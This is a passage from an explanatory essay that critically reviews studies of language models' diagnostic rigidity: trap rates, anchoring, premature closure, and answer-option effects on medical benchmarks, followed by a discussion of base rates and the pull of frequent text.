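A fixed preference for one disease can also raise the trap rate. Suppose a model always chooses pneumonia over bronchitis when a patient might have either. If pneumonia is the right diagnosis in the control, the model gets the control right and the trap wrong. If bronchitis is right in the control, the model gets the control wrong and the pair doesn't count. Its trap rate is therefore 100 per cent.

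Models may miss such patients. Chen and colleagues found high trap rates for diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which resemble more common conditions like anxiety and flu. Relying on a disease's base rate, which is how common it is before anything is known about the particular patient, is sensible when the evidence is balanced but a mistake when a finding should have changed the diagnosis. A preference for common diseases would be easier to detect if each disease were the control's diagnosis equally often.

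### Are stronger models more rigid?

To explain the results, Chen and colleagues propose that a larger model learns the usual patterns so well that it becomes overconfident in its first impression, which they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They point to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got the most controls right and had trap rates above 50 per cent.

The table shows all 15 individual models tested. The last three columns cover only pairs where the model got the control right, and the last two of these are calculated from the published figures.

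| Model | Controls right, % | Both right, % | Kept old diagnosis (trap rate), % | Switched to right diagnosis, % | Named another disease, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 47.1 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 11.3 | 54.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
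| DeepSeek R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 27.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.1 | 11.1 | 44.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.9 | 11.7 | 53.9 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5 | 11.4 | 43.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 39.7 | 11.3 | 47.6 | 28.4 | 24.0 |
| Lingshu-32B | 27.7 | 6.2 | 54.2 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
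| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 41.8 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 6.5 | 1.2 | 44.0 | 18.3 | 37.7 |

The full table only weakly supports the claim. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model of moderate size, has the highest trap rate, and GPT-5 has only the sixth highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another leading model of 2025, has the second lowest. Among the three Qwen3 models, the smallest has the highest trap rate.

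Across all 15 models, the correlation between accuracy on the controls and the trap rate is about 0.49. Without Lingshu-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B, the two smallest and weakest models, the correlation falls to 0.26. Both often named a third disease in the trap case, which lowers a model's trap rate without making it more flexible. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, but it switched to the right diagnosis less often than GPT-5.

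Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. The results show that getting more controls right doesn't protect a model from the traps, but not that becoming stronger makes a model more rigid.

### How typical are the control cases?

A mental set can form only where there is a usual answer. Chen and colleagues describe each control as a typical patient for whom the statistics favour the right diagnosis, but they deliberately chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. If the DDXPlus probabilities are correct, the statistics barely favour either diagnosis for these patients, and the trap cases should be easier than the controls.

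An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a previous collapsed lung makes another one four times as likely relative to an embolism, and that a previous clot makes an embolism four times as likely relative to a collapsed lung. Suppose also that the odds are even for the control patient, who has had a collapsed lung before. Without that history, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of an embolism. Adding a previous clot raises them to 16 to 1, which are the trap patient's odds. A solver who weighed the evidence correctly would therefore find the trap patient much easier to diagnose than the control.

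The probabilities may not be accurate, though. Chen and colleagues' system got 69 per cent of the controls right, which shouldn't be possible if they were all toss-ups. Some controls may therefore be more typical than the selection rule suggests.

Either way, the rule makes the results hard to interpret because it removes patients who clearly fit one disease, the ones most likely to prompt a familiar diagnosis. A model that keeps diagnosing a collapsed lung may have a mental set, or it may just be bad at weighing one piece of evidence against several others. Controls in which one diagnosis was much more probable than the rest would test rigidity better.

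MedEinst's figures don't give a model's selectivity either, because they don't show how often it gave the trap's diagnosis in the control.

### Did GPT-5 miss the finding or dismiss it?

Chen and colleagues also sorted errors into three categories, based on what the model had written in its reasoning. In "blindness" the model never mentions the key finding, in "underthinking" it gives the finding too little weight, and in "overthinking" it explains the finding away. These categories closely match the errors that Bruner and Postman's students made with the trick cards.

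GPT-5 showed blindness in over 35 per cent of its errors, according to the paper's introduction. Another 43 per cent of its errors almost certainly involved underthinking, and 22 per cent overthinking. The introduction gives these last two figures as shares of the cases where GPT-5 acknowledged the finding, but that would leave 35 per cent of those cases without a category, and the three figures add up to 100 if they are all shares of total errors. On that reading, GPT-5 mentioned the key finding in about 65 per cent of its errors, and about two-thirds of those were underthinking and one-third overthinking.

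It's also unclear whether the figures describe GPT-5 alone. The caption of the chart showing them refers to reasoning models in general, and an appendix says the analysis covered GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B.

If the figures are right, the model had already written down the finding in most of the cases it got wrong, so pointing it out would help in only some of them. But GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own. Human experts checked a subset and mostly agreed. The written reasoning may also not match how the model reached its answer.

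### When the right answer disappears from the list

Another way to test whether models rely on familiar answers is to keep the patient's case the same and change the answer options. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* led by Suhana Bedi. Her team took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that no other option was correct, 68 questions remained.

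All six models did worse on the changed questions. The last column converts each drop into a number of questions.

| Model | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Net loss out of 68 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2 | 26 |

The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. This agrees with the mARC results, although six models are too few to show that reasoning is the cause. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help them reach the right answer. The study didn't include GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might do better.

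According to The Decoder, the researchers conclude that the models mostly match patterns instead of reasoning. The drop shows that many right answers depended on seeing the right option in the list, but there are possible reasons for that other than pattern matching. The changed question is harder, because a model has to decide that every named option is wrong instead of just picking the best one. A model might also avoid "none of the other answers" because exam writers often include it as a filler.

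A useful control would replace a wrong option with "none of the other answers" and leave the right one in place. If a model then chose "none" too often, it would be treating ordinary cases as exceptions. Doctors should take the same test, since they may also find it harder to reject four diagnoses than to choose one.

The change did not make the patients in this study any less typical, so the results are evidence about how models use a list of options, and only indirect evidence about how they treat an unusual patient.

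### An osteosarcoma at 42

All these tests use written questions or computer-generated patients. A study from a hospital in Xi'an, China, shows a similar error with a real patient. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, Shi and Tong (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, on 42 patients with bone tumours or similar growths. The model received each patient's scans, age, sex and a brief history. Biopsies had already established the right diagnoses.

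One patient was a 42-year-old man with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in his forearm near the wrist. The textbook patient is 10 to 20 years old and has the tumour in the thigh or shin. This man's scans showed aggressive bone destruction and a large mass in the surrounding tissue.

When Shi and Tong told the model to act as a specialist in bone tumours, it described these signs correctly. But its first-ranked diagnosis was giant cell tumour, which is usually benign and most common between ages 20 and 40. It ranked osteosarcoma third, with the comment "Considering the patient's history and age, this is less likely." The model mentioned the deciding detail but gave it too little weight.

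When they told it to act as a radiologist and gave it access to reference texts, it diagnosed synovial chondromatosis, a benign joint condition. This time it described the scans as showing small, scattered spots and no bone destruction, which fitted the diagnosis but didn't match the images.

The model was often wrong about other patients too, so the man's age alone does not explain its error. It ranked the right diagnosis first for at most 12 of the 42 patients, depending on its instructions. The study used smartphone photographs of scans on a hospital monitor, with glare and distortion, because doctors in smaller clinics often share scans that way. Shi and Tong did not test clear images, another model or human readers.

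They do report that the model did very well on osteosarcoma patients who matched the textbook profile, but those patients also had different scans. To find out how much the man's age mattered, a researcher could resubmit his scans with only the stated age changed to 15. If the model then ranked osteosarcoma first, it could recognise the tumour, and his actual age had led it to rank that diagnosis lower.

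### What would reconcile the two tests?

The conflict between mARC and MedEinst isn't just due to testing different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not differ significantly from the physicians' on mARC, but it had the second-highest trap rate of the individual models on MedEinst. None of the results here come from models released in 2026, so the conflict might look different now.

One likely explanation is that the deciding details differ in strength. A missing brain makes a brain bleed impossible, while an earlier clot only makes an embolism more likely. A reasoning model may be good at ruling out an impossible diagnosis but poor at judging how much weight to give an ordinary finding.

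The details also differ in how easy they are to notice. A patient who has no brain, or who walks on his hands because his body is upside down, is so strange that the question looks like a trick, while the young man's earlier clot is one line in a long list of ordinary facts. Models may do well on mARC partly because its patients are obviously unusual.

Adding one line to the list in the young man's case could help separate these explanations. The line would say that a scan shows both lungs fully inflated. That would rule out a collapsed lung about as firmly as a missing brain rules out a brain bleed, but it would stand out no more than the clot does. If models then stopped diagnosing a collapsed lung, their trouble on MedEinst would seem to come from weighing uncertain evidence. If they still diagnosed one, they would probably be overlooking or dismissing details that don't stand out.

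mARC needs the opposite change. Giving the patient on blood thinners an ordinary brain would make the scan a sensible choice again. A model that still asked for more history would have been right about the patient with no brain for the wrong reason. New questions that have never been online would show whether the improvement since 2025 is real, and physicians should diagnose both sets without seeing the official answers. If they also disagreed about the young man with the clot, some of what MedEinst counts as rigidity would be reasonable doubt.

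## Do models keep an early conclusion when later evidence contradicts it?

mARC and MedEinst give the model all of a patient's findings at once, so any mental set it brings to the case probably comes from training. Researchers can test for a mental set formed during the task by changing what comes before a question and keeping the question the same.

### Twenty-five answers in a row

If an adult hides a toy under box A several times and then, in full view, hides it under box B, a baby of eight to twelve months will often still look under box A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song et al., 2024) adapts the test to language models, using questions with two options.

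Each prompt contained between 3 and 25 solved examples, followed by the question that counted. In the ordinary prompts, the researchers left the order of the options alone. In the A-not-B prompts, they rearranged the options so that the answer to every example was A and the answer to the final question was B. With 25 examples, the results for arithmetic and commonsense questions were:

| Model | Arithmetic, ordinary prompt, % right | Arithmetic, A-not-B prompt, % right | Commonsense, ordinary prompt, % right | Commonsense, A-not-B prompt, % right |
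|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36 | 6 | 92 | 62 |
| Llama3-70b | 28 | 24 | 92 | 90 |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86 | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50 | 28 | 94 | 92 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 83.3 per cent, is Llama3-8b's fall from 36 to 6 per cent on arithmetic as a share of its original score. Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so the model was doing badly before anyone tried to mislead it. A model that can't solve a problem and has just seen 25 As in a row has some reason to guess A, as a person would, so the drop looks more like a result of not knowing the answers than of rigidity.

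The commonsense questions are better evidence because Llama3-8b knew most of the answers. It got 92 per cent right with ordinary examples, but nearly a third fewer right when every example pointed to A. Accuracy for each of the other three models fell by only two percentage points. Han and colleagues say they used 100 questions per task, but every accuracy in their main table is an even number, which suggests they used 50, in which case a two-point drop is a single question.

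The final answer is also always B in the A-not-B prompts but apparently not in the ordinary ones, so a model that favours one letter would gain or lose points regardless of the examples. This probably explains why Qwen1.5-7b did better at arithmetic on the A-not-B prompts. Its accuracy fell by about a third when the researchers relabelled the options C and D.

A follow-up with five options avoided this problem because the right answer to the final question was E in both prompts. Each prompt had 80 examples. In the ordinary prompt, each letter was the right answer 16 times, while in the misleading prompt, A, B, C and D were each right 20 times and E never was. Both Llama3 models still did worse with the misleading examples, and the drop was larger for the smaller model.

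Asking for an explanation helped only a little. When Llama3-8b saw 25 misleading examples, having to explain its answers raised its arithmetic score from 6 to 18 per cent. It scored 48 per cent when it explained its answers without seeing any examples.

Han and colleagues conclude that people resist the effect far better, but they tested only four people, all mathematics students. Two worked through ten questions in the ordinary arrangement and two in the misleading one, and only the last answer counted. They report a difference of at most 2 per cent between the groups. Two people with one counted answer each can only score 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so either the students repeated the exercise or the figure measures something else.

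The study shows that a run of identical answers can cause a small model from 2024 to get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. This happened much less in the larger models, and the study didn't include any reasoning models.

### Twelve sums, three of them marked wrongly

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* used addition problems from an earlier psychology experiment. Six of them, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, need several steps. The other six have a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, 7 is on both sides, so the solver only has to add 5 and 9. If the long problems create a mental set, a model should do worse or take more steps on the shortcut problems after seeing the long ones.

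The table converts the published scores into problems solved.

| Model | Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | Shortcut problems alone, right out of 6 | Shortcut problems after long ones, right out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | No | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4 | 4 |

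The supposedly harmful examples raised accuracy in four of the six comparisons, made no difference in one, and lowered the score by one problem in the other. Overall, the models solved 13 of 36 shortcut problems without the long examples and 17 after them. With only six problems per comparison, one lucky answer raises a score by 17 percentage points, so we can't conclude from these figures that the examples helped either.

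The paper nevertheless concludes that the models have mental sets, because they took three steps instead of one when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. But they also took three steps when they saw only the shortcut problems, so the instruction explains the extra steps better than a habit picked up from the long problems does.

The answer key also has mistakes. It gives 15 for 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, which should be 16, and 15 again for 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, which should be 19. Among the long problems, it gives 11 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, which should be 14. If the researchers marked the answers with this key, a model that solved every problem would score four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the long ones. These are the highest scores in the paper. GPT-4o scored four out of six both times, so it may have solved every problem correctly each time.

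### From sorting cards to diagnosing patients

In the A-not-B prompts, the pattern ends at the one question that is scored, so the model has no chance to learn from a mistake. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard psychological test of flexibility, provides that chance. A person sorts cards whose symbols vary in colour, shape and number, and has to work out the sorting rule from the examiner's "right" or "wrong" after each card. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without notice, for example from colour to shape.

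Almost anyone will get the first card wrong after the sorting rule changes. The errors that matter come later, when someone keeps sorting by colour despite repeatedly being told it is wrong. Scorers count these errors separately from other mistakes. A researcher testing a language model would likewise need to know whether a wrong answer followed the old rule or no rule.

Diagnosis in stages has a similar structure, with test results in place of the examiner's "wrong". This feedback is harder to interpret, because a result may count against a diagnosis without ruling it out. Doctors distinguish anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first information or hypothesis, from premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis before checking the evidence against alternatives.

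### An oral examination

In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) turned 990 published case reports into a simulated oral examination. The model starts with a short description of the patient. It asks about symptoms and requests physical examinations, then gives a provisional diagnosis. Next, it orders laboratory tests and scans and gives a final diagnosis. In a separate run, it receives the whole case at once. The table shows how often each model's first choice was exactly right.

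| Model | Provisional diagnosis, % right | Final diagnosis, % right | Whole case at once, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 35 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 32 | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 23 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 23 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 21 | 47 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10 | 16 | 60 |

Chiu and colleagues infer that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to gather information and revise their hypotheses. The gap doesn't measure how much of the difficulty comes from revision, because a model in the examination saw only the findings it asked for and could have missed important evidence by not requesting it.

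To test whether a model that made a wrong diagnosis had gathered enough findings to make the right one, a researcher could give those findings to a fresh copy of the same model in a single message. If the fresh copy made the right diagnosis, the findings were sufficient, and either the earlier conclusion or the long conversation had caused the original error.

The researchers also had a language model sort the 738 failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 (39 per cent) to premature closure, 90 to inadequate investigations and 9 to errors in the diagnostic codes. In the passage with these figures, the researchers left an "X" in place of the number of cases and didn't say which models the failures came from or whether a doctor checked the labels.

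Changes in the models' lists of possible diagnoses are more direct evidence, and most models changed their lists a lot. Between the two stages, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped about three diagnoses per case, added about two and kept fewer than one. Grok 3 Mini kept 2.7, the most of any model, and its accuracy improved the least. (The paper's caption labels these figures correlation coefficients, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so they are presumably averages.) Grok's results are consistent with anchoring, but one model out of six is weak evidence.

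The models also tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not these were right. Chiu and colleagues call this a form of confirmation bias. But a model keeps the diagnoses that the test results seem to support, so its confidence in them should rise somewhat even if it weighs every result fairly.

Four clinicians gave provisional diagnoses for 14 cases. Their top three included the right diagnosis 68 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the models. The clinicians didn't go on to the final stage, so the study can't show how often doctors would have kept a wrong diagnosis.

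### The same findings for every model

In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) divided 1,089 published cases, with 3,760 medical images, into an average of between five and six messages each. Every model receives the same findings in the same order instead of choosing what to ask, so none can miss a result by failing to request it.

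The best of the 15 models, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, got 33.9 per cent of cases completely right, as judged by two language models. The cases are unusually difficult, since journals tend to publish uncommon ones. More reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5 scored lower with minimal effort, at 27.3 per cent, but the largest Qwen3-VL model scored slightly higher without reasoning (11.2 per cent) than with it (9.3 per cent).

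In one case, a model suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, under a patient's nail. Later findings from a skin microscope, an MRI scan and a tissue sample all supported a benign nail tumour, but the model still favoured melanoma. Yang and colleagues call this premature closure.

In another case, early scans and cells from a patient's lung suggested cancer. The growth then shrank, and a biopsy supported a form of pneumonia linked to smoking, but the model still diagnosed cancer. The researchers put this error in a different category, "information synthesis failure", although it looks like the same mistake, since in both cases the model kept an early suspicion of cancer after later findings pointed to something else.

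These two cases show that the failure can happen even when the model has the contrary evidence. Yang and colleagues give only one case for each type of error and don't count the errors, so we can't tell from their examples how common the failure is.

### Did two-thirds of wrong diagnoses stick?

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, counted how often a diagnosis changed. They gave 32 models 20 invented but realistic patients, nearly all with blood cancers. Each case had three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay, and a final stage when detailed genetic results and the patient's treatment history became available. The model could request one piece of information at a time and had to give a diagnosis at the end of each round. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini marked each diagnosis as correct, partially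 correct or incorrect.

Models completed all three rounds 630 times:

| Diagnosis in round one | Number | Fully correct in round three | Not fully correct in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 307 | 151 | 156 |
| Partially correct or incorrect | 323 | 111 | 212 |

Braitsch and colleagues see "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" in their results because 66 per cent of the diagnoses that were initially less than fully correct stayed that way. By their own figures, incorrect diagnoses persisted about a third more often than correct ones (66 versus 49 per cent), although they write that the rate was nearly twice as high.

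The models that started out correct finished fully correct 49 per cent of the time and the others 34 per cent, compared with an average of about 42 per cent for all 630. Anchoring could cause this 15-point gap, but so could differences in the difficulty of the cases and the ability of the models. A weak model with a hard case is likely to be wrong in the first round and again in the third, even if it considers the patient afresh each time.

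The marking makes the figures even harder to interpret, because the required answer becomes more detailed with each round. For one 71-year-old man, in round one the model only had to answer "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. By round three, it had to name acute myeloid leukaemia, its subtype, the pattern of chromosome damage and the risk category, and say that the disease had come back or resisted treatment.

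Of the 29 models that were correct about this man in round one, 26 were no longer fully correct in round three. One of the 26, Claude Haiku 4.5, had rightly changed its diagnosis from the marrow disorder to leukaemia and mentioned the chromosome damage, but it used a different name for the subtype and left out the risk category. The study counts this as a deterioration. Across all cases, completely incorrect diagnoses fell from 107 to 73.

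The models differed widely:

| Model | Not fully correct in round one | Of these, fully correct in round three | Fully correct in round one | Of these, still fully correct in round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 8 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 14 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
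| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The two Claude Opus models corrected 13 of their 14 wrong first diagnoses, so models can revise an early conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of its nine, although it had done best on the altered riddles. Resisting a famous answer may therefore be a different ability from revising one's own. But nine cases is a small sample, and Gemini may have lost marks for missing details rather than for sticking with the wrong disease.

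### Stopping too soon

A model can also keep an early conclusion by not looking for evidence that might contradict it. In this study, the models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26 per cent in the last, when the genetic results became available. Models that gathered more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

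Premature closure is one possible cause of this pattern. Another is that some models stopped asking because their requests had so often failed. Only 59 per cent of requests produced new information. The rest were invalid, came too early or needed rewording, and the test ended a case after too many wrong requests. Braitsch and colleagues also suggest that models lose track of earlier results as the conversation grows, sometimes to more than 10,000 tokens by the last round.

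Two models responded differently to the case of a 32-year-old woman with a large chest mass that threatens her airway. She once had Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system.

In round one, only two of the 32 models gave the expected answer, that the Hodgkin lymphoma had come back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first favoured another lymphoma, one that begins in the chest.

In round two, tissue results become available. One test, FISH, shows whether particular genes have broken off and joined the DNA elsewhere. In this patient, MYC and BCL2 have both done so, which means she has an aggressive "double-hit" lymphoma that needs more intensive treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained this finding, wrote that the result ruled out its first diagnosis, and changed to the right one. GPT-OSS-20B diagnosed diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a more general category.

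In round three, the expected answer is double-hit lymphoma, but GPT-OSS-20B repeated its round-two diagnosis, DLBCL. In its reasoning, it noted that it needed to request FISH and that a double-hit lymphoma would call for intensive treatment. It then wrote, "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit", and recommended the standard chemotherapy.

GPT-OSS-20B identified the test that could prove it wrong, then decided without it. This is a clear case of premature closure, but it doesn't show the model keeping a conclusion despite contrary evidence, because the model never received that evidence.

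The scoring also doesn't reveal that the expected answer in round one is the wrong disease. A model that gave that answer had to change its diagnosis to stay correct. One of the two models that began with Hodgkin lymphoma did so.

### When "anchoring" is only a label

Braitsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 look for reasoning errors in 1,008 written records from 17 models, including its own. It found errors in 89 (9 per cent). The most common were premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation). The researchers checked a random sample of 50 records.

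This is a much lower rate than the two-thirds of faulty diagnoses that stayed faulty. Either most of those had causes other than anchoring, or anchoring seldom shows in what a model writes. The labels can't settle which, because some of the published examples don't fit them:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning about the woman with the chest mass appears under "confirmation bias", which the researchers define as attending selectively to supportive evidence. Yet the model had just abandoned its diagnosis because of a test result, and the grader's own comment says it reached the right one.
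- Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed a lung infection in all three rounds for a 56-year-old woman and missed the return of her bone marrow disease. The grader called this anchoring. But she did have a fungal pneumonia, so nothing in the later rounds contradicted the model's diagnosis. It had found one of two illnesses and stopped.
- The same model kept a wrong diagnosis for a 67-year-old man with skin lumps after a transplant, which the grader rated as severe anchoring. In its reasoning, the model noted that its previous diagnosis had been marked partially correct, and it then treated the diagnosis as settled. The test had apparently told the model that it was on the right track.

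Other labels have firmer support because the test records every request. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in a 78-year-old man without asking for any results. Its treatment plan included a blood count, which would have pointed to his leukaemia, but it made its diagnosis before seeing one. Readers can tell from the recorded requests that it stopped early, without having to judge its reasoning.

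To show that a model anchors on early information, researchers need a comparison like the one in the A-not-B study, where only the earlier material changes. For example, they could give the model the same patient's findings in two orders. If it diagnoses melanoma when the suspicious photograph comes first and a benign tumour when the biopsy comes first, the order has affected its conclusion. If it gives the same wrong diagnosis both times, something other than the order caused the error.

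That experiment would still not show how much a finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. Medical schools assess this judgment with script concordance tests. Test-takers read a description of a patient and a possible diagnosis, then are given one new finding and rate how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Each answer earns credit according to how many members of a panel of experienced doctors chose it.

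For the young smoker in MedEinst, the question would be how far a previous clot in a vein should lower the probability of a collapsed lung. If most of the panel chose −1, a model that answered 0 would give the clot too little weight, and one that answered −2 too much. If the panel split evenly between 0 and −1, keeping the first diagnosis would be defensible.

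## Why do models favour the familiar answer, and what changes that?

In a script concordance test, a doctor can be right to keep a diagnosis after a finding that counts against it. Similarly, a model may favour the familiar answer because it is the most likely one. But the model may have no other answer to choose from, or its training may have made the familiar answer easier to produce than the correct one.

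### Choosing from a fixed list

Many image classifiers, including some that read X-rays, have a fixed list of labels. The classifier computes a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays has only three labels and produces these scores:

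| Label | Score | e^score | Probability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Healthy | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so the classifier can't output "none of these". The figure of about 94 per cent means only that pneumonia fits much better than the other two labels. If the X-ray shows a tumour, which isn't on the list, all three labels may fit badly, with scores of −6, −9 and −10. The gaps between the scores are the same as before, so softmax again gives pneumonia about 94 per cent.

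One remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and leave them unclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for those it classifies correctly. A hospital could therefore send every case with a top probability below a set threshold to a radiologist. But some unfamiliar inputs still get a high probability, and the tumour would pass any threshold below 94 per cent.

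A detector could look at the raw scores instead, since −6 is far below 4. However, usual training rewards only a high probability for the right label, which depends on the gaps between scores, so it doesn't ensure that an unfamiliar picture gets low scores.

Atypical cases are particularly hard to detect this way because they resemble a familiar category, as a five-legged dog resembles an ordinary dog. A photograph of a shoe, by contrast, looks nothing like a chest X-ray.

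An unusual case may also belong to a category on the list and be hidden by the category's average. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that looked for collapsed lungs. It gave a random patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random patient without one 87 per cent of the time. But many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The figure was 94 per cent for them and 77 per cent for those without a drain, who most need a diagnosis. The classifier had probably come to rely on the drain as a familiar cue. Separate results for each subgroup reveal such a failure, but only if someone has thought of the subgroup.

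Language models can write "none of these", so a fixed list of answers limits them only when a test or program imposes one. Even when the list includes that option, models may fail to choose it when it is correct. When Bedi's team replaced the right answers in a medical exam with "None of the other answers", all six models lost accuracy.

### When the common disease is still the best guess

Suppose a familiar disease is 50 times as common as a rare one among patients with a certain complaint. A test then produces a finding that is 20 times as likely in patients with the rare disease. To combine the two, divide the first number by the second:

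50 / 20 = 2.5

The familiar disease is still ahead by 2.5 to 1, so a doctor who names it is not being rigid, even though the finding points to the other disease. Stronger findings change the answer:

| How much likelier the finding is under the rare disease | Odds, familiar to rare | Chance of the rare disease, % |
|---|---|---|
| No finding yet | 50 to 1 | 2 |
| 20 times | 2.5 to 1 | 29 |
| 500 times | 1 to 10 | 91 |
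| Impossible under the familiar disease | 0 to 1 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the patient has one of the two diseases. Two findings together can also make the rare disease the more likely one when neither would alone. If each finding is 20 times as likely under the rare disease, and neither affects the chance of the other among patients with the same disease, the pair is 400 times as likely under the rare disease. The rare disease is then 8 times as likely as the common one.

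The base rate of a familiar disease stops mattering only when a finding is impossible under that disease, as with mARC's patient with no brain. The car wash question is similar, because the goal of washing the car rules out walking. But when Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash, that goal only shifted the models' preference towards driving, as if it were one more piece of evidence.

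Base rates can therefore explain some apparently rigid answers, but they can't justify all of them. If MedEinst's probabilities are right, base rates don't justify the errors models make on it, because Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable.

A language model also has no direct measure of how common a disease is. It learns from text, which may mention a disease often because many people have it or because many people write about it. The two often coincide, but a model that relies on how often a disease is mentioned can favour a diagnosis that isn't the most likely one.

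### The pull of frequent text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that language models keep traces of their original training, which was to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a smaller degree, when the input is likely too. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, each with a single correct answer that shouldn't depend on how probable the text is.

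One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

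GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When told to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four of the comparisons:

| Task | What differs | Common or likely version, % right | Rare or unlikely version, % right |
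|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shifted message | The decoded sentence | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | The reversed sentence | 97 | 53 |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | The rules of the game | 42 | 23 |
| Encoding a message with a shift of 13 | The original sentence | 21 | 11 |

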